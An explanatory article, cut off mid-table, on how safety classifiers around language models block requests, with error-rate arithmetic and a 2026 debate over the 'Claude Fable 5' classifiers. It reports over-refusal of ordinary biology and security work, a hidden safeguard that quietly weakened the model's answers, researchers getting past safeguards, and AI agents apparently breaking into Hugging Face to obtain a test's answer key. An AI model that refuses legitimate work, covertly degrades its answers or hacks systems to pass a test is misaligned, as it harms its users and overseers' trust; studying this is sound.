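# Auditing the safety classifiers around language models and reporting wrongly blocked requests

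## How layered safeguards work and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is an AI system, separate from the language model it guards, that checks whether a request or answer falls in an area the developer prohibits, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build such systems. An input classifier checks what goes into the model, and an output classifier checks what comes out. Layered safeguards combine these classifiers with the model's own training to decline certain requests, monitoring of conversations after the fact, and checks on accounts.

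A classifier makes a false negative, or miss, when it lets a harmful request through, and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. False positives often affect people asking ordinary questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about lab results and symptoms, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An audit of such a system has to count both kinds of error and identify which layer made them. The developer also has to report errors, which involves deciding what to tell the people it blocked and what to tell everyone else.

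### The path of one request

A system administrator might ask a model for a script to test whether the company's mail server has a known security flaw. This request is dual-use because an intruder could send the same words to prepare an attack on the server.

What happens next depends partly on who the administrator is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an unusually full public account of such a pipeline, describes the safeguards around the model the company released in September 2026. OpenAI gives security researchers it has vetted a more permissive setting. It gives accounts it assesses as higher risk a stricter one, under which the model refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally do.

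The input classifier, typically a smaller model than the one it guards, comes first. It gives the request a score and fires if the score passes a threshold set by the developer. A developer who worries more about missing harmful requests than about complaints will set a low threshold, which also stops a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

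A classifier can flag a message without blocking it. In OpenAI's pipeline, a fast topical classifier picks out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, the safety reasoner, which compares the response with a list of threats and can block it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes another option, called response steering. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's message, and the model then answers under those instructions.

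A model refusal occurs when a request gets past the input classifier but the model declines it because of its training. In a classifier block, a classifier stops the request or the answer, regardless of how the model would have responded. If the block comes before the model has run, nobody knows what the model would have said.

Chat products show an answer as the model produces it, a few tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the output classifier has to check the text as it appears and can cut the answer off in the middle. Because it scores unfinished text repeatedly, a single spurious spike in the score could end a harmless answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that averages the score over neighbouring tokens for this reason. The system also evaluates the answer together with the request, because attackers had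 got models to write in riddles and code words that look innocent on their own.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that run on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. When the pattern of activations suggests that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the output, runs a separate check, and resumes or blocks the answer depending on the result.

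Even if the administrator gets the script, the provider can still review the exchange later and act on it. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for attempts to get around its safeguards. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to catch conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a stricter blocking setting, suspension or a ban.

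Action against an account can also affect people who sent nothing suspicious. Many people use a model through another company's product, which calls the model over an API (a software interface). OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for such companies, warns that OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation that does not label its requests by end user.

### What a user can meet

| Outcome | What the user sees | Where it comes from |
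|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The model declines in its own words | The model's training |
| Classifier block | A notice, an error, or an answer that is empty or breaks off | An input or output classifier |
| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model | A classifier, followed by rerouting |
| Delay or pause | The answer stalls, then continues or ends | A further automated check |
| Hidden intervention | An ordinary-looking answer that a safeguard has weakened or changed | A safeguard that gives no notice |
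| Warning | A message about the account's conduct | Review of the account |
| Restriction, suspension or ban | Loss of some abilities, or of all access | Review of the account |

Developers do not use these names consistently, and they report blocks in different ways. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, uses "refusal" for what the table lists as a classifier block. Anthropic's block reaches the customer's software as a technically successful response, with the word "refusal" in one field and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio" in another. OpenAI's arrives as an error with the code cyber_policy, which can mean either that one request was stopped or that access was suspended. A company that searches its logs only for errors will therefore miss Anthropic's blocks.

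Falling back to another model makes a block less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to one of Anthropic's Opus models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system in Codex, the company's coding product, where monitors route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cybersecurity skills.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean a violation. Some checks pause the model's work for reasons unrelated to the user's conduct, because OpenAI also monitors whether the model is overstepping its instructions during a task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the checks can interrupt legitimate work, including work with no apparent link to cybersecurity.

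Hidden interventions are the hardest to count, because users can't report what they don't notice. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by the blogger mkotlikov, drew attention to a hidden safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. The safeguard was present at launch, and Anthropic replaced it with a fallback two days later, as the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) records. Response steering belongs in the same row of the table whenever users don't learn of the added instructions.

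### Four outcomes and four rates

A classifier that gives a yes or a no can be right in two ways and wrong in two. It can block a harmful request (a true positive) or a harmless one (a false positive). It can let through a harmless request (a true negative) or a harmful one (a miss). Four rates summarise how often each happens:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks.
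- **False positive rate** is the share of all harmless requests that it blocks.
- **Precision** is the share of blocked requests that were really harmful.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all requests that are harmful.

Recall and the false positive rate describe how the classifier treats each sort of request. Prevalence describes the traffic. Precision depends on all three:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

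People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, but the two can give very different impressions of the same system. On the same day, a classifier can wrongly block only 0.4% of harmless requests (its false positive rate) while 98% of its blocks are mistakes (a precision of 2%).

In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.01%. The classifier has a recall of 95%, so it blocks 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5. Its false positive rate is 0.4%, so it also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Of its roughly 4,095 blocks, 95 are correct, a precision of 2.3%. A better classifier with the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% wrongly blocks about 500 requests. Its precision is 16%, which means about five in six of its blocks are still mistakes.

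### Why rare harm makes most blocks mistaken

Precision is low because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so wrongly blocking even a tiny fraction of them produces more false positives than there are harmful requests to catch. To make even half its blocks correct, this classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one harmless request in roughly 10,500. Raising recall hardly helps, since a classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests at a 0.4% false positive rate would have a precision of 2.4%.

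The same classifier looks quite different on other traffic. In each row below it reads a million requests with a recall of 95%.

| Harmful share of requests | False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 95 | about 4,000 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 9,500 | 3,960 | 71% |
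| 1 in 2 | 0.4% | 475,000 | 2,000 | 99.6% |

The bottom row resembles a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Precision measured on such a set is almost useless for predicting precision on production traffic, the requests that real users send to a deployed model. Recall and the false positive rate are more useful, but only if the test prompts resemble the real ones.

A classifier with low precision can still be useful. In the example, about 1 in 43 blocked requests is harmful, more than two hundred times the rate of 1 in 10,000 among all requests. Whether stopping 95 harmful requests justifies interrupting 4,000 users depends on what those 95 could have led to, which error rates don't measure. Accuracy is misleading here because a classifier that never blocked anything would be right 99.99% of the time, against 99.6% for this one.

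By the same arithmetic, if a developer banned people after a single block, and each request came from a different person, about 42 of every 43 bans would affect harmless users. Waiting for a pattern of blocks before banning someone helps less than one might hope, because the same harmless users tend to be blocked repeatedly. A toxicologist whose ordinary work triggers the classifier once, for example, will probably trigger it again.

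Rates per request also understate how likely a user is to be wrongly blocked at some point. Someone who sends 200 harmless requests, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false positive, has a 55% chance of at least one. At 0.05%, the chance is just under 10%. Clustering again makes these figures inexact, because many users will never see a block while a few see them daily.

Developers often report the block rate, which is the share of all requests, harmful and harmless, that the classifier stops. They can measure it without deciding which blocks were mistaken. When harmful requests are rare, the block rate is very close to the false positive rate (0.41% against 0.4% in the example). It gives an approximate ceiling for the false positive rate but doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier misses.

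### How errors combine across layers

When any layer can block a request, a harmless request must pass every layer to get through. Suppose the input classifier wrongly blocks 0.3% of harmless requests and the output classifier 0.2%. If they never err on the same request, together they block 0.5%. If the input classifier blocks every harmless request that the output classifier would, the total is 0.3%. The combined rate is therefore between 0.3% and 0.5%, or about 3,000 to 5,000 of the hypothetical million requests, and the separate error rates aren't enough to narrow that range. If the errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.4994%, close to the sum, because two rare errors seldom coincide by chance.

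Misses, by contrast, become less common as layers are added, because a harmful request has to get past every layer. If the layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example, with illustrative numbers, for prompt injection, an attack that feeds a model instructions meant to override its own. The model alone stops 60% of direct attacks, the input classifier 70% and the output filter 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through all three, compared with 40% for the model alone. However, the input and output guardrails together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

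A layer wrongly blocks some legitimate requests even where it adds little protection. In the same worked example, the attacker can hide the instructions in a document the system retrieves, which the input classifier does not check. Adding the input classifier then lowers the share of successful attacks only from 80% to 76%.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates understates how often harmful requests get past all of them, because attackers look for one request that beats every layer, and layers trained on similar data may share blind spots. OpenAI trains its model to handle dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is clearly right for reducing misses, but it also blocks more harmless requests, because layers that err on different requests push the combined false positive rate towards the sum of their individual rates. In the two-layer example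 the increase is at most 0.2 percentage points, which a developer worried about weapons will usually accept.

Developers can instead require two classifiers to agree before a request is blocked. For example, if a screening classifier that uses little compute checks every request and flags 5% of the harmless ones, and a classifier that uses more compute checks only those and confirms 2% of the flags, the false positive rate is 0.1%. Out of a million harmless requests, 50,000 get a second check and 1,000 are blocked. The screening classifier can flag requests readily because its flags alone don't block them. Anthropic compares this to escalating a case to a manager. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic, the screening stage sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

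Requiring two classifiers to agree before blocking a request lowers recall. If the screening classifier flags 98% of harmful requests and the confirming classifier upholds 97% of those, the pair catches about 95%. Later stages cannot catch harmful requests that the screening classifier missed.

The 2% in this example is the confirming classifier's false positive rate on requests that the screen has already flagged, and it could arise in two ways. The confirming classifier might wrongly block 2% of harmless traffic, whether or not the screen flags it, in which case adding the screen cuts false positives twentyfold. Or it might wrongly block only 0.1% of harmless traffic when used alone, with all of those mistakes falling within the 5% that the screen flags. In that case, the screen saves computing costs but prevents no false positives.

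The two cases differ in whether the classifiers' errors are independent, and the likelihood ratio measures how much independence helps. This ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate, and it is the factor by which a block multiplies the odds that a request is harmful. It is about 240 for the classifier with 95% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, studied the automated scorers that judge simulated attacks on AI systems. They show that a two-stage cascade multiplies the two scorers' ratios, but that the benefit falls to that of one stage when the scorers' errors are correlated. In the invented traffic, two classifiers with those rates and independent errors would block 90 of the 100 harmful requests and only 16 harmless ones if both had to flag a request before it was blocked, a precision of 85%. If the two always erred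 together, precision would stay at 2.3%.

Some cascades mix both rules. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, sets two thresholds on a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations and needs very little compute. The probe decides the clear cases, and requests that score between the thresholds go to a language model. Both stages can wrongly block requests, so their false positives add. If the probe wrongly blocks 0.02% of harmless requests and sends 3% to the language model, which wrongly blocks 1% of those, the total is 0.02% plus 0.03%, or 0.05%.

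The independence of real classifiers has to be measured. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted attacks and found that a probe and a text-reading classifier agreed less with each other than two text-reading classifiers did. This is good evidence that the probe and the text-reading classifier miss different attacks. Because the comparison used only attacks, it doesn't show whether they also make different mistakes on harmless requests.

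## Four views on how blocked requests should be judged and reported

People who agree on how many harmless requests a classifier blocks can still disagree about whether that number is acceptable. In the 2026 arguments over Claude Fable 5, people took four positions. Anthropic defends blocking broadly at first because this lets it release a strong model early. Security practitioners and biologists see the work lost to wrongly blocked requests as a harm that developers should measure and limit. Free-expression groups hold that when a company restricts people, it owes them notice, a reason and an appeal. Advocates of outside audits think nobody should have to rely on a developer's own figures.

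### Block broadly, release, then narrow

On launch day, 9 June, Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It called the safeguards stricter than ideal and promised to narrow them.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a small set of questions related to biological weapons. The company no longer thought this was enough, because it feared that well-funded groups would seek help with risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. They outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

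Anthropic argued in August that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from the fallback. The alternative to accepting some wrongly blocked requests was to delay Fable for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

This argument relies heavily on the fallback. If Anthropic had withheld Fable, biologists would have kept using Opus, the company's next most capable line of models. Anthropic instead released Fable behind a broad classifier, so biologists still have Opus for biology and can use Fable for other work. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback.

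A short formula captures the comparison of errors. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, M the damage if it succeeds, and c the cost of blocking a harmless request. Let q be the chance that a block actually prevents the damage, instead of sending the attacker to another tool. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × q × M > (1 − p) × c

In a hypothetical case, misuse does a million times as much damage as one mistaken block, and a request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. If a block always prevents the damage, blocking prevents ten times as much expected damage as a mistaken block causes, so it makes sense to stop a request that is almost certainly innocent. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere 95% of the time (q = 0.05), blocking prevents only half as much expected damage as a mistaken block causes, and the developer should let the request through.

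Anthropic's case is strongest in biology, where its assessments suggest that Fable could give an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". It is weaker for a cybersecurity classifier that the company added in June. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

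Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and that, Anthropic says, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In the formula, q for this behaviour is close to zero.

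Anthropic has another justification for blocking low-risk requests. Many jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) work only narrowly. If the classifier has a wide safety margin, an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. That is a good reason to have a margin, but a weak reason to block this particular technique when doing so also blocks ordinary debugging. The export controls probably explain the decision better, since the government lifted them on the day Anthropic announced the new classifier.

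Anthropic has since narrowed some safeguards, as it promised. In August it rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, retrained the classifier on new examples, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, and the company says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, but it also widened the safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable of cyberattacks. Each stronger model can bring back some of the overblocking that Anthropic had removed from the last one, so "then narrow" may describe a cycle that never ends.

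### Wrongly blocked work as a harm

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable came out. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who wrote that the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, reported that simply asking for secure code triggered the safeguards.

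These remarks came from the first days of a release and can't show how often requests were wrongly blocked. But they do describe mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, since it later listed secure coding, debugging and news about cyber activity among the things its cybersecurity classifiers should allow.

Sean O'Connor and the threat researcher Thomas Roccia had similar complaints after using Fable for weeks. O'Connor (2026) reports in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* that anything with a hint of security sent them back to Opus 4.8, and sometimes so did questions unrelated to security. Both otherwise thought highly of the model, and O'Connor called it an "easy button" for people who don't work in security.

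Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, made the fullest argument for this view after reading the Amazon report. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers asked Fable to fix code that contained known or planted flaws, then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches. Defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day, so Moussouris concluded that no developer could remove the capability without making the model worse at defence.

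After Anthropic released its new classifier, Moussouris wrote that the prediction had come true. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, and that those that most need AI's help with security are left with the weaker model when a classifier flags their work. Moussouris also compares the situation to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and browsers shipped with weak ciphers, which made data easier to steal.

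Moussouris argues that "not all guardrails need to go", only those most likely to obstruct defenders and raise computing costs. The well-known claim that attackers will carry on with other models began as an argument against the export controls. It applies to classifiers only where other models match Fable. They did so on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but Anthropic says they don't on the most dangerous biology.

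The best-documented loss comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which was investigating a break-in by AI agents in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team sent real attack commands and exploit code to commercial frontier models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team switched to running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own hardware.

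Hugging Face did not name the providers, and Fortune (2026) did not name the company behind the blocked model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable, and attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's models, which were trying to get the answer key to a cybersecurity test.

Despite the block, Hugging Face finished in hours an investigation that would usually take days. It ran the model itself, which kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. A hospital or a small firm might not have the hardware or staff to do the same.

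The case is also hard to fix by adjusting a threshold. Log analysis and incident response are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, but the text of an attack looks much the same whether the attacker or the victim submits it. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Separating the two requires information about the user, so developers have turned to programmes that vet users in advance.

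Biologists report that classifiers block harmless tasks because of their subject. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity, and wanted to translate it from C++ into Rust. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) reports that Fable immediately flagged the detailed translation plan and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already ported several other programs with Opus models, so the fallback offered nothing new.

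*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) suggests that blocking can spread to the models biologists use as fallbacks. Constantinides and Quick asked how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA before they look for microbes. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, although its predecessor Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, marked Opus 5's answer at 75% and the two best open-weight answers at 85%; one of those two cost five cents. Because five other models answered, the test is good evidence that this refusal kept no dangerous knowledge out of anyone's reach, though one question marked by one person is weak evidence about which model is best.

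The complaint was still current in November, when Turner (2026) warned in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* that anyone doing real biology with the newest version would probably hit a guardrail. Yet Turner had just asked Fable 5.2, in one prompt, for a web page that simulates DNA sequencing, and it built the page without a block.

Researchers who build tests of excessive refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, collect harmless prompts that sound dangerous and count how many a model declines. These counts give people who complain about wrongly blocked requests a measure they can hold developers to. An outside test of Fable 5 on seconds0.pages.dev used ordinary exam questions and found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120, including all 15 on high-school biology. Supporters of this view want developers to publish such figures beside their results on attacks and to treat a high count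 as a defect.

### Notice, reasons, appeals and public counts

A developer could have a very low false positive rate and still mistreat the people it wrongly blocks. This concern comes from the debate over social media. The Santa Clara Principles, first drafted in 2018 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-society groups and academics, call on platforms to publish how many posts they take down, notify the users affected and let them appeal. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank led by Jacob Mchangama, has extended the concern to chatbots, arguing that vague rules and broad refusals restrict lawful expression and access to information.

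The argument is that a user knows why they asked a question, while the developer can only guess. Telling users that a request was blocked and letting them appeal gives them a chance to explain why they asked. Public counts let everyone else see how often the developer guesses wrong, and whether the mistakes fall mainly on one profession or subject. On this view, a low error rate doesn't excuse silence, because anyone wrongly blocked still has a claim against the company.

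Fable 5's hidden safeguard against frontier model development was close to an isolated test of this principle. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It caused an uproar within hours, even though that share is tiny and far more people had their biology questions openly sent to Opus.

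The critics were AI researchers and policy writers rather than free-expression groups. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to the lack of notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes him as saying that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it lent weight to the charge that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the imbalance of power, which even full notice would not fix, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for research that it was hindering elsewhere.

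Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a post by frb1, reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time, whereas an invisible safeguard can be narrower and produce very few false positives. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

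If that is right, notifying users has drawbacks, including for other harmless users. Moussouris, a critic of these safeguards, also suspects that the presence or absence of a refusal gives information away. But outsiders have almost no way to test the claim that a hidden safeguard makes few mistakes. Anthropic's reversal suggests that the company did not think its word alone was enough to sustain the policy.

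The visible fallback, together with the reason given to customers' software, provides notice and some of the explanation. Trusted access programmes loosen safeguards for professionals vetted in advance, so they can't replace an appeal for a patient whose question about a blood test has just been blocked.

### Independent checking

Almost every figure in Anthropic's defence comes from Anthropic: the 95% of sessions without a fallback, the 0.03% of traffic, the 85% cut in biology fallbacks and the 99% of attempts blocked. The company holds the traffic data, trains the classifier and decides what counts as a mistake. It has reasons to report few misses to governments and few false positives to customers. The figures may still be accurate, but readers cannot check them.

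The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, and let outsiders assess that evidence. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote third-party audits of frontier developers. Supporters often compare these audits to financial ones, in which independent auditors check a company's accounts for investors.

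Anthropic accepts much of this. It has promised to give government partners access to its models and their safeguards before release, and it wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Outside testing can push a developer towards more false positives if the testers look only for misses. The UK institute, for example, tried to get harmful answers out of Fable. The Amazon report did push Anthropic in this direction. Outsiders found a gap, and within three weeks Anthropic had closed it with a classifier that interrupts more routine coding. No outside body with comparable influence was counting the harmless requests that were blocked. An audit that covered both kinds of error would meet the auditors' demand for verification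 and the defenders' demand that lost work should count.

### Where the views are compatible

A developer could act on all four views at once by launching with a wide safety margin, telling users about every block, publishing its false positive rate, and letting an auditor check both that rate and what the classifier misses. Notice, appeals and audits work with a strict classifier as well as a lenient one.

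The first two positions are also closer than their tone suggests. Anthropic agrees that blocking harmless requests does harm and has worked to reduce it, and Moussouris agrees that some safeguards should stay. They disagree about how much, in particular fields, a block denies an attacker (q) and hinders a defender during an incident (c).

Disclosure causes a more serious conflict, because details that help a user contest a block can also help an attacker work out what the classifier will allow. Audits partly resolve this, since an auditor can examine details that a developer can't safely publish. This reassures the public about the system as a whole but doesn't tell a particular user why their request was blocked.

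### The questions that divide them

- What is an error? When Fable sends a toxicologist's question to Opus, Anthropic's classifier has done what the company intended. The toxicologist has lost a legitimate piece of work.
- Can anyone measure it? To judge a block, someone has to know what the user meant to do. Misses are harder still, because a successful attacker has no reason to report one.
- Which layer made it? Patro saw a flag and an offer of another model, which points to a classifier. Many complaints say only that the model refused.
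- Must fewer false positives mean more misses? Anthropic says its August classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use biology while stopping far fewer ordinary questions. If so, better training can reduce one error without a matching rise in the other, at least for a time.
- How much should a developer disclose about a block, given that the explanation may reach an attacker too?
- Does refusing an answer resemble taking down a post? The Santa Clara Principles concern people who have already spoken. Someone who meets a classifier block has lost assistance, and may be able to get it from another model.
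- Do appeals work? Hugging Face needed its logs analysed during an attack, and a reversal the following week would have been useless to it.
- Who should check? Government testers have the expertise to handle dangerous material, but the US government also took Fable offline on the strength of a report that Moussouris considers harmless. Private auditors would probably depend on developers for access, and perhaps for their fees. Users can run tests without anyone's permission, though they see only their own requests.

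## What counts as a false positive

People who count false positives use one of two standards. Some count a block as an error when the classifier blocked something the developer's written policy allows. Others judge by the real risk of harm and count a block as an error when answering the request would not have helped anyone do damage.

A block can be correct under the classifier's policy and still be an error because the question was harmless. In June 2026, a question to Fable 5 from a pupil about how plants make sugar would probably have been blocked, because Anthropic had set the classifier to stop almost all biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the test of exam questions on seconds0.pages.dev, counts any block of a harmless question as an error, including all 15 of its blocked high-school biology questions. Someone checking the classifier against its policy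 could have marked most of those blocks correct.

False positives can be judged against the developer's policy or against harm, and both standards have weaknesses. The developer writes the policy, so it can lower its false positive rate by prohibiting more requests, even though users get no more answers. Harm is harder to manipulate, but nobody observes it directly. To show how hard it is to separate harmful from harmless biology, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist may ask about such toxins for a harmless purpose, but the answer could also help a poisoner. Whether blocking the chemist is a mistake depends on whether "harmless" describes the person asking or the answer.

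Anthropic uses both yardsticks. Its September system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which is the policy yardstick. Its August post on biology starts from much the same definition, but also says the company knew that blocking almost all biology would produce many false positives. That makes sense only if the test is whether the blocked request is harmful.

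### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

Fable 5's new classifiers covered four areas at launch. In cybersecurity, they screened for exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) and other hacking activity, such as scouting a target or moving from one compromised machine to the next. In biology and chemistry, they sent most requests to Opus 4.8. The other two areas were distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models.

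Harm is a difficult test to apply to distillation. A distiller may send thousands of ordinary questions, and the harm comes from collecting the answers. If a classifier blocks these questions, someone labelling them one at a time would call every block a false positive.

The classifiers also check files, web search results, memory and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. If someone asks for a summary of a web page that happens to contain exploit code, the request is harmless but the page may not be, and anyone labelling the block has to decide whether to judge the request or the page.

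### The safety margin and the four cyber categories

Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, because the classifier's scores can be wrong. If the threshold were exactly where the policy divides allowed requests from prohibited ones, some harmful requests would score low enough to pass, so Anthropic lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe.

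When it redeployed the model in July, Anthropic published the policy behind its cybersecurity classifiers, which sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended behaviour | Is a block an error under the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block every request | No |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; breaking into a client's network to test it | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users | No, even if the client gave permission |
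| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | Disputed |
| Benign use | Debugging; analysing logs | Allow | Yes, though Anthropic attributes such blocks to the margin |

The prohibited category covers techniques that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, although defenders use some of them regularly. High-risk dual-use work is routine for security professionals, and only the person's identity and authority distinguish it from an attack. Blocking a penetration tester who has a signed contract is therefore correct under the policy but a mistake when judged by harm.

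Some similar tasks fall at opposite ends of the scale. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, while debugging malware is prohibited. An analyst who asks why a captured sample keeps crashing could be doing either.

A block's category can also change over time. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it and low-risk if they can, so a competitor's new release can turn a correct block into a margin block. Anthropic makes a similar point about jailbreaks using Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. A model that revealed it in December 2021 would have helped attackers a great deal, but scanners now detect it.

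Anthropic can also change what counts as a false positive by changing its policy. When Fable 5.1 came out, the policy began to allow searches for flaws in source code, so blocking one became an error. The policy still didn't allow the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working from.

### Whether a deliberate block is an error

Anthropic describes blocks on benign work as "false positives as part of the safety margin", which suggests that a deliberate block within that margin is an error. The argument for reporting these blocks as errors is that the user loses the same answer whether the company intended the block or the classifier misclassified the request. If developers could leave out deliberate blocks, the one with the widest safety margin might report the lowest error rate.

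The argument against counting blocks caused by a cautious threshold as false positives is that an error rate should measure whether the classifier works as designed. Retraining can help a classifier that confuses debugging with hacking, but to reduce blocks caused by a cautious threshold, the company has to change how much risk it accepts. If one number combines the two, a rise could mean a worse classifier or a more cautious company. Requests blocked because of a cautious threshold are also only probably harmless, so blocking one can be reasonable even if the person turns out to be innocent.

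Engineers need the narrower count, which excludes margin blocks. The case for including them is stronger in a published count, because the margin blocks requests from the public, who can't see where the threshold is.

The choice of what counts as a false positive can greatly change the reported rate. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models three tasks on each of 430 vulnerabilities from real software and hacking competitions. The tasks were to find and explain the flaw (analysis), show that someone could trigger it (a proof of concept), and build a working exploit. Security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher scores where less work remained to turn it into an attack. The researchers treated every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky, and varied the score at which a proof of concept counted as risky.

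OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 analysis requests and all 430 requests for a proof of concept. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused every proof of concept, along with about half of the analysis requests. Nearly all of these refusals came from the providers' filters and not from the models themselves. The share of safe requests refused, worked out from the study's counts, depends on where the line falls:

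| Requests treated as safe | Number | Refused by GPT-6 Astra | Refused by Opus 5.5 |
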